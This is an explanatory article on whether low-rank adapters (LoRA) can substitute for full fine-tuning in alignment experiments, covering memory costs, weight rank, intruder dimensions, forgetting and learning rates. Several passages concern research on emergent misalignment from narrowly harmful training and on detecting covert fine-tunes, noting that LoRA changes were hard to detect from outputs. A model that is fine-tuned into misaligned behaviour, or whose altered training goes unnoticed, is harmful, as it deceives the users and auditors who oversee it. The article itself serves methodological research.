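# LoRA as a Substitute for Full Fine-Tuning in Alignment Experiments

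## How LoRA works and why alignment experiments use it

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model after pretraining, the long and expensive first round. A pretrained language model can continue almost any text. Developers fine-tune it on a far smaller set of examples so that it answers questions, follows a house style or refuses dangerous requests. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend, also use fine-tuning to give a model a flaw on purpose, or to try to remove one, and then look at what else changes in its behaviour.

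Many alignment experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on called an adapter and leaves the model's own weights (the numbers that training normally adjusts) unchanged. Researchers often use the results to draw conclusions about fine-tuning in general, but whether that is justified depends a good deal on what they measured.

### Fine-tuning with every weight free

A language model computes mostly by multiplying lists of numbers by weight matrices. The usual architecture, the Transformer, is a stack of similar blocks. Each block has attention matrices, which carry information between positions in the text, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) matrices, which process each position separately and hold most of the weights. Full fine-tuning can change all of these weights.

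The training signal comes in two main forms. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), someone supplies prompts x together with the responses y that the model should give, and training adjusts the weights Φ to maximise

Σ log P_Φ(y_t | x, y_<t),

the summed log-probability of each token of the response (a token is a word or piece of a word), given the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the response. The model writes its own, a grader of some kind scores it, and training makes responses that scored better than expected more likely. Both signals end in a gradient, a list that gives for each trainable weight the direction in which to move it, and an optimizer (usually one named Adam) takes the step. The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA is separate from the choice of signal: Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method with supervised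 examples but described it as independent of the training objective.

### What an adapter adds

Hu and colleagues started from a hypothesis about the difference between a weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. They guessed that this difference has a simple structure, so that a product of two thin matrices could stand for it. LoRA therefore freezes the original matrix W and uses in its place

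W' = W + (α/r) B A.

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. Training changes only A and B. The model passes each input through the frozen W and, separately, through A, which reduces it to r numbers, and then B, which turns those numbers into an output of length d_out. The model then adds the two results. When r = 1, A computes a single number from the input, and that number sets how much of one fixed direction the model adds to the output.

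Hu and colleagues initialize A with random values and B with zeros, so the product BA is zero and the adapter initially leaves the model unchanged. On the first step only B changes, because the gradient for A contains B as a factor and is therefore zero. This gives LoRA a built-in warm-up that full fine-tuning lacks. While B is still small, changes in A have little effect, so the effective learning rate (the size of the steps) rises over the course of a run, as Schulman (2025) points out in *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

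An experimenter has three things to choose besides the learning rate.

The rank r is the number of independent directions that the update to a matrix can have. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion weights, where the full rank of a matrix is as high as 12,288. They also observed that LoRA can express roughly any update that full fine-tuning can if every weight matrix has an adapter of the same rank as the original matrix. This doesn't establish which of those updates training will find.

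The scaling factor α sets how strongly the adapter affects the model's output. Hu and colleagues noted that tuning α under Adam does roughly the same thing as tuning the learning rate, so they kept α fixed. LoRA divides α by the rank r so that experimenters can change the rank without searching for a new learning rate.

The target modules are the matrices that receive adapters. Hu and colleagues put adapters only on attention matrices and left the MLP matrices frozen, for simplicity and to save parameters. Schulman recommends adapters on every layer, especially the MLP layers. "We used LoRA" is therefore an incomplete description of an experiment without the rank and target modules, because it covers setups as different as a rank-4 adapter on two attention matrices per block and a rank-256 adapter on every layer.

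Such configurations differ widely in their number of trainable weights. At rank r, LoRA adds r(d_in + d_out) trainable weights to a d_out × d_in matrix. For a square matrix of side 4,096, rank 32 adds 262,144, about 1.6 per cent of the 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has 32 blocks. Each block has seven such matrices, and their values of d_in + d_out sum to 81,920. Rank 1 on all of them therefore adds 2.6 million trainable weights, and the output matrix, which turns the final result into a choice of token, brings the total to about 2.75 million. Schulman rounds this to 3 million, roughly one trainable weight for every 3,000 in the model. At rank 256 his figure is 0.70 billion, nearly a tenth of the model.

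### Where the saving comes from

LoRA saves some computation and a great deal of memory. Schulman derives the computational saving by counting multiplications for an N × N weight matrix W. Full fine-tuning needs N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and N² to compute the gradient of W, for a total of 3N². LoRA freezes W, so it skips the third step, but it adds 6NR multiplications for the two thin matrices of rank R, for a total of 2N² + 6NR. With N = 4,096 and R = 32, LoRA needs 68 per cent as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. (The count leaves out the attention computation itself, which grows with the length of the text.) Hu and colleagues measured a slightly smaller saving on GPT-3. Their throughput rose from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU, so a given run took about a quarter less time.

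LoRA became the default more because it saves memory than because it cuts computation by a third. By a common accounting, training with Adam takes 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a high-precision copy and 8 for the two running averages Adam keeps. This matches the rule of thumb in the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) of 16 GB per billion parameters, or about 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. With LoRA, the frozen weights need only 2 bytes each. For Llama-3.1-8B they take 16 GB, and a rank-32 adapter on all layers adds about 1.4 GB at the full 16 bytes per weight, not counting working memory for intermediate results. The largest consumer graphics cards can hold that. Li and colleagues mention a 7-billion-parameter model that individual users can now fine-tune on a single 24 GB card. On GPT-3, Hu and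 colleagues cut the memory requirement from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) show the gap in practice in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, where they trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, both ways. They trained rank-32 adapters on all linear layers, using a variant of LoRA that scales differently with rank, on a single GB10, the chip in an NVIDIA desktop machine. For full fine-tuning, they had to split the model across eight H100s, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each. This roughly matches the rule of thumb, since 32 billion parameters at 16 bytes each need 512 GB and eight H100s have 640 GB. Drake and Eberstadt report that 32 billion parameters was the largest size at which they could run both methods on their hardware.

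By the same rule, full fine-tuning of a model with a trillion parameters would take 16 TB of memory, the combined capacity of 200 H100s. Most direct comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning therefore use small and medium-sized models, and an academic group that trains an adapter on a very large model usually cannot check it against full fine-tuning.

Adapters are also easier to store, serve and remove. For GPT-3 at rank 4, with adapters on two attention matrices per block, a saved adapter takes 35 MB, while a saved copy of the whole model takes 350 GB. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapters plus the base model take about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies. This helps in alignment experiments, which produce many variants because they compare a harmful dataset with its harmless control and use several random seeds and doses. Schulman notes that one server can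 hold many adapters in memory and sample from them at the same time. Removing the adapter restores the exact original model, which is convenient for before-and-after comparisons.

Less forgetting is another common reason given for using LoRA, but freezing the base weights doesn't guarantee it. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* lists it as a benefit on the grounds that the model keeps its general abilities when the base weights stay frozen. However, the adapted model uses W + (α/r)BA, so a large enough BA can damage an old ability even though W is unchanged. LoRA may still reduce forgetting in many cases, but researchers have to measure how much an adapter makes a model forget.

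### How common the substitution is

Li and colleagues call LoRA the de facto standard among parameter-efficient methods, which train only a small number of weights. Alignment researchers have also adopted it, though not uniformly. The literature on emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data) is typical. Drake and Eberstadt report that Betley and colleagues, who first described the effect, reproduced it in an open 32-billion-parameter model with rank-32 LoRA adapters. Wang and colleagues used full fine-tuning throughout. Turner and colleagues also obtained the effect with full fine-tuning, but from different training data, and Soligo and colleagues compared the two methods in an appendix. Treating these papers together as findings about "fine-tuning" therefore combines results from two methods, and sometimes from two datasets.

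For researchers who rent their training, the provider may have already chosen LoRA. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, lets users write a training loop on an ordinary computer while the company runs the GPUs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* states that the service implements LoRA, "not full fine-tuning". One reason is economic, since adapters let several customers' runs share hardware in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*. The default rank is 32, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) counts 14 models at launch and more than 20 added since, in sizes from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, and describes the first customers as AI researchers who wanted to avoid running their own GPUs. The Virginia course also teaches fine-tuning through Tinker, so some of the next cohort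 will learn LoRA first and full fine-tuning later, if at all.

Thinking Machines Lab also published Schulman's article, the best-known argument that a well-configured adapter can match full fine-tuning. The company therefore sells a method that it has argued is adequate. This is no reason to dismiss the experiments, since others can repeat them using the instructions in Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of a popular open training library.

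Businesses that use commercial fine-tuning services can't always tell whether a model is trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning. *Own Your Intelligence*, a tutorial from the data-platform company Snowflake, explicitly has the reader use LoRA to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 business decisions. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) describes a service in which customers upload data, accept preset settings and get back model weights in a standard file format, but it doesn't name the training method. The format can hold either an adapter or a whole model, so it doesn't show which method was used. Crusoe may well name the method elsewhere, but an experimenter who used such a service and had only this kind of description could not say which method the result was about.

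### Four meanings of "stand-in"

Some experiments need no equivalence at all. If the worry is what happens when ordinary users fine-tune an open model, and ordinary users train adapters, then an experiment with adapters tests the real thing. Drake and Eberstadt make a point of this kind when they argue that the cheaper method is the likelier one at scale. The difficulty begins when the adapter stands in for something else, such as the training that a large developer applies to all the weights of its own model. "Stand-in" can then mean any of four things:

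- Same target performance: both methods reach the same loss, score or reward on the task that the model was trained on.
- Same forgetting: both cost the model the same earlier abilities, to the same extent.
- Same off-target behaviour: both models behave alike on inputs unrelated to the training task, for example when a model trained on faulty code gets a question about politics.
- Same internal change: both methods alter the weights, and the activations that the weights produce, in a similar way.

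Evidence that LoRA meets one of these grades does not show that it meets the next. Loss on the training task constrains what a model does with prompts like those in the training data, but networks with billions of weights can reach the same loss and still respond differently to any other prompt. Most of the published support for LoRA concerns target performance. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, Hu and colleagues reported average scores of 87.2 for LoRA and 86.4 for full fine-tuning with the small language model RoBERTa-base, and 91.3 and 91.1 with the larger DeBERTa-XXL. They took the full fine-tuning scores from earlier publications. Schulman measured loss in his supervised runs and reward in reinforcement learning. None of these results measure whether a LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned one would give the same answer to a lonely user who asks for advice.

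Tests of forgetting go further, but they usually rely on benchmarks with right answers, in subjects such as mathematics or general knowledge. A model can keep all its mathematical ability and still start making harmful suggestions. Even if a LoRA-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one made harmful suggestions at the same rate, their internal changes might differ. That may not matter for a study that only counts bad answers. It matters a lot for one that locates the bad behaviour in a particular direction of the activations and proposes to monitor or remove that direction, because full fine-tuning might have produced a different one.

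Drake and Eberstadt measured the last two grades separately. For off-target behaviour, they asked models they had trained on code eight open-ended questions that were not about code, and had another model judge the answers. For internal change, they recorded the average activations before and after training and computed how far the shift pointed along a direction associated with misaligned answers.

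## The case that LoRA and full fine-tuning are different operations

LoRA and full fine-tuning already differ on the first training step. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix W, and η for the learning rate. Under plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning first changes the matrix by

ΔW = −η G.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, derive the corresponding change for LoRA. Because B starts at zero, it comes to

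ΔW = −η (α/r)² G AᵀA,

where A is the random matrix that LoRA starts with. A has only r rows, so the factor AᵀA removes every part of the gradient outside r randomly chosen input directions. At rank 16, in a matrix with 4,096 inputs, that leaves 16 directions out of 4,096. Later steps train A as well, so these directions can turn towards more useful ones, but the total update never contains more than r of them.

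LoRA and full fine-tuning can start differently and still produce the same result, so the serious argument that they are different operations is about the finished models. On this view, the low-rank constraint changes which solution training finds, even when both methods score equally on the training task.

### What each method learned and forgot

Much of the evidence comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on programming and on mathematics. The model is now old and weak, so its scores matter little today, but people still cite the pattern in them.

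Biderman and colleagues trained models on programming and mathematics in two ways. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, either Python code or mathematical web pages. Instruction fine-tuning used question-answer pairs, about 110,000 for programming and 395,000 for mathematics, which the model saw up to 16 times. To make the comparison fair, they put LoRA adapters on every matrix in the Transformer blocks, tried ranks 16, 64 and 256, set α to twice the rank, and tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

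They measured learning on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They measured forgetting by averaging the model's accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. A higher average means the model has kept more of its earlier ability. Random guessing would score about 0.33.

| Training | Best task score, LoRA rank 256 | Best task score, full | General score at the end, LoRA rank 256 | General score at the end, full |
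|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 0.224 | 0.263 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 0.203 | 0.293 | 0.616 | 0.618 |
| Code, instructions | 0.498 | 0.497 | 0.517 | 0.414 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 0.634 | 0.642 | 0.567 | 0.559 |

On raw text LoRA fell well behind. The rank-256 adapter needed 20 billion tokens of code to reach a score that full fine-tuning had nearly reached after 4 billion. At rank 16, 20 billion tokens of mathematics took the model to 0.158 on GSM8K, hardly above the 0.145 of the untrained model. On instruction data, rank 256 closed the gap, but the lower ranks that most people use did not close it on code: after four passes rank 16 stood at 0.358 and rank 64 at 0.417. Alignment experiments usually train on question-and-answer data, often at rank 32, so they fall in the range where the answer depends on the task. (Whether these gaps reflect the adapter's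 capacity or its tuning is a separate dispute.)

Forgetting depended even more on the subject. Training on code made the fully fine-tuned model forget much more than the LoRA model, while training on mathematics made both forget nearly the same amount when LoRA used rank 256. One likely reason is that the mathematical web pages were mostly ordinary English, so neither method had to change the model much.

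Biderman and colleagues also found evidence against the view that the two methods are different operations. They trained models with both methods on a broad mixture of conversations, science problems, code and other tasks, which is closer to how developers make a chat assistant. Even at rank 16, LoRA scored within one standard error of full fine-tuning on a test of conversation quality, although that test has only 80 questions. After two passes through the data, full fine-tuning had caused slightly less forgetting than LoRA, but by the sixth pass it had caused the most.

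"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" also measured how varied the models' answers were. Each model trained on code instructions wrote 50 solutions to every HumanEval problem, and the distinct solutions were counted. The fully fine-tuned model produced fewer than the original model, and LoRA fell in between. Counting exact strings is crude, as the paper notes, because two programs can differ only in layout. Still, the result suggests that LoRA preserves more of the original model's range of behaviour than full fine-tuning does, which would matter to an experimenter counting rare bad answers.

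### One trade-off curve or two

A model that changes less will forget less, so LoRA could forget less than full fine-tuning simply because it changes the model less. To test this, researchers plot how much each trained model learned against how much of its earlier ability it kept. Longer training usually increases both learning and forgetting, which traces out a curve. If LoRA's points fall on the same curve as full fine-tuning's, then LoRA is roughly a weaker version of full fine-tuning, and an experimenter could get a similar result by stopping a full run early. If they fall on a different curve, the two methods forget different amounts for the same amount of learning.

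A standard approximation shows why there could be two curves. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, use it to analyse how far an update Δθ raises the loss on the original pretraining data:

L(θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ L(θ₀) + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ.

Here θ₀ is the weights after pretraining and H is the curvature of the loss around them. The formula has no first-order term because pretraining ended near a minimum. It implies that halving the size of an update cuts the forgetting to about a quarter. Two updates of the same size can still cause very different amounts of forgetting, because the loss curves steeply in some directions and is nearly flat in others. LoRA and full fine-tuning would therefore cause different amounts of forgetting at the same update size if they tended to move the weights in directions of different curvature.

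In Biderman and colleagues' data, whether LoRA or full fine-tuning had the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting depended on the dataset. LoRA did better on code, most clearly in instruction training, where rank-256 LoRA after four passes and full fine-tuning after eight had nearly the same HumanEval score. The LoRA model still scored 0.631 on the general tests, while the fully fine-tuned one had dropped to 0.446. The extra passes explain part of this gap, but full fine-tuning was already down to 0.512 after four. Full fine-tuning did better on mathematics. In the raw-text runs, the two tradeoff curves overlapped until about 4 billion tokens, when full fine-tuning pulled ahead with no extra forgetting. In the instruction runs, full fine-tuning had a slight edge throughout.

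Liu and colleagues think that the comparison by Biderman and colleagues was incomplete because it varied only the length of training, using the one learning rate that gave each method its best task score. Liu and colleagues plotted runs at many learning rates, using Llama-2-7B and GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model that they pretrained themselves. For every LoRA checkpoint on GPT-2, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided that they fine-tuned with the optimizer used in pretraining. When they kept only the best-scoring learning rate for each method, they reproduced the earlier result that LoRA learned less and forgot less.

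This is a good correction to the slogan, since much of LoRA's reputation for gentleness seems to come from comparing it with full fine-tuning at an aggressive learning rate. But on Llama-2-7B, Liu and colleagues trained only on mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had also found full fine-tuning ahead. LoRA's large advantage on code has not been tested this way on the 7-billion-parameter model. (Liu and colleagues included code in their GPT-2 experiments, but measured loss rather than working programs.) A correction in full fine-tuning's favour also doesn't support equivalence. If a full run can always beat the adapter on both axes, the two methods are still on different curves, but in the opposite order from the one people expected.

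The choice of adapter also affects the trade-off between learning and forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) improves LoRA's trade-off by adding a penalty during training. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six adapter methods and found that LoRA forgot the least in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, which used an unusually high learning rate, LoRA forgot the most. A claim about how much LoRA forgets is therefore hard to use without the learning rate.

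### The rank of a full update

The second line of evidence looks directly at the weights, with a tool called singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD rewrites any matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term acts like a rank-1 adapter that measures the input pattern v and adds the output pattern u. These patterns are called singular vectors. The singular value σ is the term's strength, and by convention the strongest terms come first. The input patterns are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output patterns. The rank of a matrix is the number of terms with nonzero strength, so the update from a rank-16 adapter has at most 16 such terms.

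Hu and colleagues had guessed that the update from full fine-tuning would need only a few terms. Biderman and colleagues checked this on the models they had fully fine-tuned on raw Python code. They subtracted the original weights from the trained ones, decomposed the difference and counted how many of the strongest terms were needed to account for 90 per cent of its variance. One 4,096-by-4,096 attention matrix needed more than 1,500. Across the model, the earliest checkpoint they examined, at 250 million tokens, already needed 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. The required rank rose with further training and was higher in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices.

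The high-rank updates found in full fine-tuning appear to contradict the assumption on which LoRA was built, but the task may not require them. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that low-rank solutions may well exist; they showed only that full fine-tuning doesn't typically find them. They also found that adding a little random noise to a matrix produces much the same spectrum of singular values, so a high measured rank may reflect many tiny changes with no bearing on the task. They measured rank only for continued pretraining, where LoRA did lag, and suggest that instruction fine-tuning might give lower ranks.

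Results from Shuttleworth and colleagues support this reply. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which Hu and colleagues had also used, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then measured each update's "effective rank", an estimate from its singular values of how many terms carry real information. Full fine-tuning's updates were consistently above 400, out of a possible 768 for most matrices. Yet a rank-1 adapter reached 86.8 per cent accuracy on the same task, against 87.5 per cent for full fine-tuning, so the hundreds of extra terms were hardly necessary for the task score.

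For alignment experiments, this reply is less conclusive than it appears. The terms that the task doesn't need are still in the fully fine-tuned model, and they act on every input. Any noticeable effect they have will be on off-target behaviour, which the task score doesn't measure.

The cap on rank does not fully explain the difference. Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained adapters at rank 768, which removes the cap for most of RoBERTa's matrices. The update's effective rank rose above 100 when they set α to twice the rank and stayed below 50 when they fixed α at 8, both far below full fine-tuning's 400. Training a product of two matrices seems to favour simpler updates even when the product could express any update.

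Adapters also tend to change the weights less than full fine-tuning does. In the reinforcement-learning runs in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA's total change to the weights was about a seventh of full fine-tuning's. LoRA also left the embedding layer (which turns tokens into numbers) and the output layer unchanged, while full fine-tuning altered both. Those runs put no adapters on these two layers, but LoRA can be applied to them. Schulman's parameter counts, for example, include an adapter on the output matrix.

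### Intruder dimensions

Two updates can differ in rank and still change the original matrix in much the same way, so Shuttleworth and colleagues examined how fine-tuning changed the matrix's main singular vectors. For each weight matrix, they computed the SVD before and after fine-tuning. They then compared the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in the tuned matrix to every singular vector of the original, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They called a tuned vector an intruder dimension if its highest similarity to any original vector was below a threshold ε.

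A vector can be unlike any of the original vectors, even though together they span the whole space, because it can have a small component along each one. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, its highest cosine similarity to any of them can be as low as 1/√4096, or about 0.016.

LoRA models had many intruder dimensions and fully fine-tuned models had almost none, even at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to existing terms, while LoRA added new ones strong enough to rank among the top ten. In the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues released, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions at LoRA ranks up to 256 but none in a rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics. Changing the random seed or switching to any of four popular LoRA variants made almost no difference.

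Intruders arise partly for geometric reasons. A strong term added to a large matrix in a random direction will almost certainly be nearly perpendicular to all the existing singular vectors, so it will show up as an intruder. The product BA makes strong terms more likely because multiplying two matrices tends to exaggerate the differences between their singular values. When Shuttleworth and colleagues gave A equal singular values, froze it and trained only B, the number of intruders dropped sharply.

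Models with more intruders in their weights also tended to forget more. In a sweep of learning rates on RoBERTa, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no significant relation to accuracy on the task. For the Llama-2 models, the correlation with forgetting was weaker, at 0.59. At large learning rates, the LoRA models had many intruders and forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model, although at ordinary settings they forgot less.

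Correlation leaves open whether the intruders cause the forgetting, so Shuttleworth and colleagues intervened on them. They took the strongest intruder in each matrix and multiplied its strength by a factor λ, leaving the rest of the matrix alone:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1) uσvᵀ.

At λ = 1 nothing changes, and at λ = 0 the intruder is gone. They then measured accuracy on the task again, along with the loss on text like the model's pretraining data. These are some of the results at λ = 0.3, as percentage changes, where forgetting means the rise in pretraining loss that fine-tuning had caused:

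| Model and training data | Rank | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 256 | −4.3% | −12.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 16 | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| RoBERTa, sentence pairs | 8 | −1.9% | −23.1% |
| RoBERTa, sentence pairs | 1 | −8.3% | −14.5% |

A control experiment on RoBERTa instead weakened an original singular vector of similar strength. This made forgetting worse, so the improvement doesn't come from weakening just any strong singular vector. This is the best evidence in the debate that LoRA's structural signature affects behaviour.

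The paper's claim that the intervention reduces task performance only minimally is a little generous. It holds for mild weakening, and for the rank-256 mathematics model it holds even at λ = 0.3. At rank 16, the same intervention removed 15 per cent of the mathematics accuracy, so the intruder dimension there held much of what the model had learned. With a low-rank adapter, an experimenter can't assume that removing the side effects will leave the trained behaviour intact.

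Shuttleworth and colleagues found an exception in the models trained on code instructions. When they looked beyond the top ten vectors, LoRA and full fine-tuning had very similar distributions of intruders, which they attributed to the large jump from ordinary language to code. The best-known experiments on emergent misalignment also train on code, so it isn't safe to assume that their adapters differ from full fine-tuning in the usual way.

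Two other results bear on how much intruders matter. RoBERTa reached about the same task accuracy with α fixed at 8 as with α set to twice the rank, but the fixed setting produced more intruders at high rank and more forgetting. Two LoRA runs can therefore match on the task and still differ elsewhere. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found many intruders in PiSSA, a variant that starts its adapter from the strongest singular vectors of the original matrix. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, PiSSA forgot the most in all 39 comparisons that held the model, capacity and learning rate fixed. That is what one would expect if intruders cause forgetting, though the two studies were not designed to test this together.

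### Training on one task after another

If each adapter adds its own intruders, they should accumulate over a series of adapters. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging the adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new one. LoRA and full fine-tuning began at equal accuracy. LoRA had forgotten less than full fine-tuning after one round of training, but over several rounds it lost its earlier tasks faster at every rank, and the lowest ranks lost the most. The number of intruders grew with each task under LoRA and stayed low under full fine-tuning.

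*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for BERT-base, a model of similar type and size. Over five runs, full fine-tuning forgot 19.9 per cent on average and LoRA 0.6 per cent. But LoRA also finished with lower average accuracy, 59.5 per cent against 64.5. Since it forgot so little, it must have learned less to begin with, so this looks like the old pattern of learning less and forgetting less. Shuttleworth and colleagues started from equal accuracy, which makes theirs the cleaner test of whether the methods differ in kind, although it covers only one small model and one order of tasks.

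The result matters for any alignment experiment that trains in stages, for example by giving a model a bad habit and then trying to train it away. If the experimenter merges an adapter after each stage, a loss of the earlier behaviour may be partly due to the merging. Keeping the adapters separate, as Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend, prevents the effects of merging from accumulating but makes the procedure less like full fine-tuning.

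### Detecting a fine-tune

Structural differences would matter in practice if they affected the tools auditors use to find out how a model was changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes one such tool. It compares the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of unrelated text, and can often recover the subject of the training data from the difference. No one appears to have tested directly whether tools that read weights or activations work equally well on adapter-trained and fully fine-tuned models.

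*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a customer could tell from a model's outputs alone that a provider had changed the model without saying so. The method sends the single letter "x" many times and compares the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. Across five open models, it could detect as little as one step of full fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect, both with this method and with the two older methods tested. The experiment matched the two kinds of training by number of steps, not by how much the model had learned, so LoRA may have been harder to detect simply because it changed the model less.

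A detector that reads weights and was developed on adapter-trained models might rely on intruder dimensions, and it would then miss most fully fine-tuned models, which have almost none. Tools that read activations could also have trouble, given the reversed persona direction that Drake and Eberstadt report. An auditor who has tested a detector only on adapters doesn't know how well it would work on a fully fine-tuned model.

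## The case that well-configured LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Schulman argues that, on most post-training datasets, a LoRA run with a few details set correctly improves as fast as a full fine-tuning run on the same examples and reaches the same final performance. He doesn't claim that the two methods are the same operation, but differences in the weights would matter less if both methods learned equally well.

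He first argues that a small adapter should have room for whatever a model can learn from a fine-tuning dataset, because the dataset holds megabits or gigabits of information, while a model with a trillion weights holds terabits.

### The design

Schulman trained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on two public datasets, Tulu3 for instruction following and OpenThoughts3 for long worked reasoning. He compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, making one pass through the data. He swept the learning rate for every condition so that neither method would lose merely because of a badly chosen rate, and he kept the rate constant within each run.

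He measured log loss, the average of −log P over the tokens of the reference answers, rather than the quality of the model's own answers. Log loss is less noisy than a benchmark score and gives smooth trends across ranks and dataset sizes. A difference of 0.01 nats, the unit of log loss here, means one model gives each correct token about 1 per cent more probability on average.

For each rank, Schulman plotted the lowest loss that any learning rate had reached by each step. Each curve therefore combines different runs, and shows the best loss an experimenter could have achieved by choosing the right learning rate and stopping at that step.

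The loss curves for full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA nearly coincide. Both are straight lines when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of training lowers the loss by about the same amount. Low-rank adapters follow this line at first, then fall behind, sooner at lower ranks. They keep learning, but less efficiently, which Schulman attributes to the adapter running out of capacity.

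The match isn't perfect. With a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other. Schulman suggests this may be random variation between datasets.

### Why one learning rate suits many ranks

With the scaling factor α fixed at 32, Schulman found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512, though it was lower at rank 1. Early in training, the curves for different ranks were so close that he worried a bug was making the program ignore the rank setting.

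The explanation is the factor 1/r. The adapter's contribution to the weights is an average of r simple terms, multiplied by α:

(α/r) B A = α · (1/r) Σ b_i a_iᵀ.

Here a_i is the i-th row of A and b_i is the i-th column of B. Each a_i starts as a random draw from the same distribution, whatever the rank, and each b_i starts at zero. On the first step the optimizer moves every b_i by the same rule, so all r terms have the same expected value. Their average has that expected value at any rank, and a higher rank makes the first update less noisy without making it larger.

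This works because the optimizer is Adam. Under plain gradient descent, the first update contains the factor (α/r)², so it shrinks as the rank grows. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate however large the gradient is, which removes one of the two factors of α/r.

Schulman also shows that LoRA's four settings (the initial scale of A, separate learning rates for A and B, and α) reduce to two quantities that matter. Multiplying A's initial scale and learning rate by p, multiplying B's learning rate by q, and dividing α by pq leaves training unchanged, apart from a small constant in Adam. One of the two remaining quantities sets the size of the first updates, and the other sets how many steps it takes to move A away from its random start.

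### Ten times the learning rate

In Schulman's experiments, the best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, in reinforcement learning as well as in supervised training. To check the ratio across models, he swept both methods on 14 Llama and Qwen models with Tulu3 and fitted a formula of the form

learning rate ∝ M · (2000 / hidden size)^(p + q).

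The hidden size is the number of values the model passes from layer to layer for each token. M and q describe what changes under LoRA, and p can differ between the Llama and Qwen families. The best fit had M = 9.8 and q = 0, so the ratio didn't depend on model size. Schulman suggests a ratio nearer 15 for runs of under about 100 steps, based on evidence he calls anecdotal. One pass through 3,000 examples in batches of 32 takes 94 steps, so some small alignment experiments fall in that range.

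He has no satisfactory theory for why the ratio is ten. Treating a full-rank adapter as comparable to full fine-tuning gives a ratio of the hidden size divided by 2α, but that is 64 for a hidden size of 4,096 and an α of 32.

In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) worked out how the learning rate η must shrink as a layer's width n grows if each step is to change the layer's output by a fixed amount. For simplicity, they assumed that every weight moves by exactly η in the direction that helps. In full fine-tuning, n weights feed each output and all push the same way, so the output moves by about ηn and η must shrink like 1/n. In a standard adapter, the main effect is a product of changes in the matrices A and B, which comes to about η²n, so η needs to shrink only like 1/√n and LoRA can use a larger learning rate.

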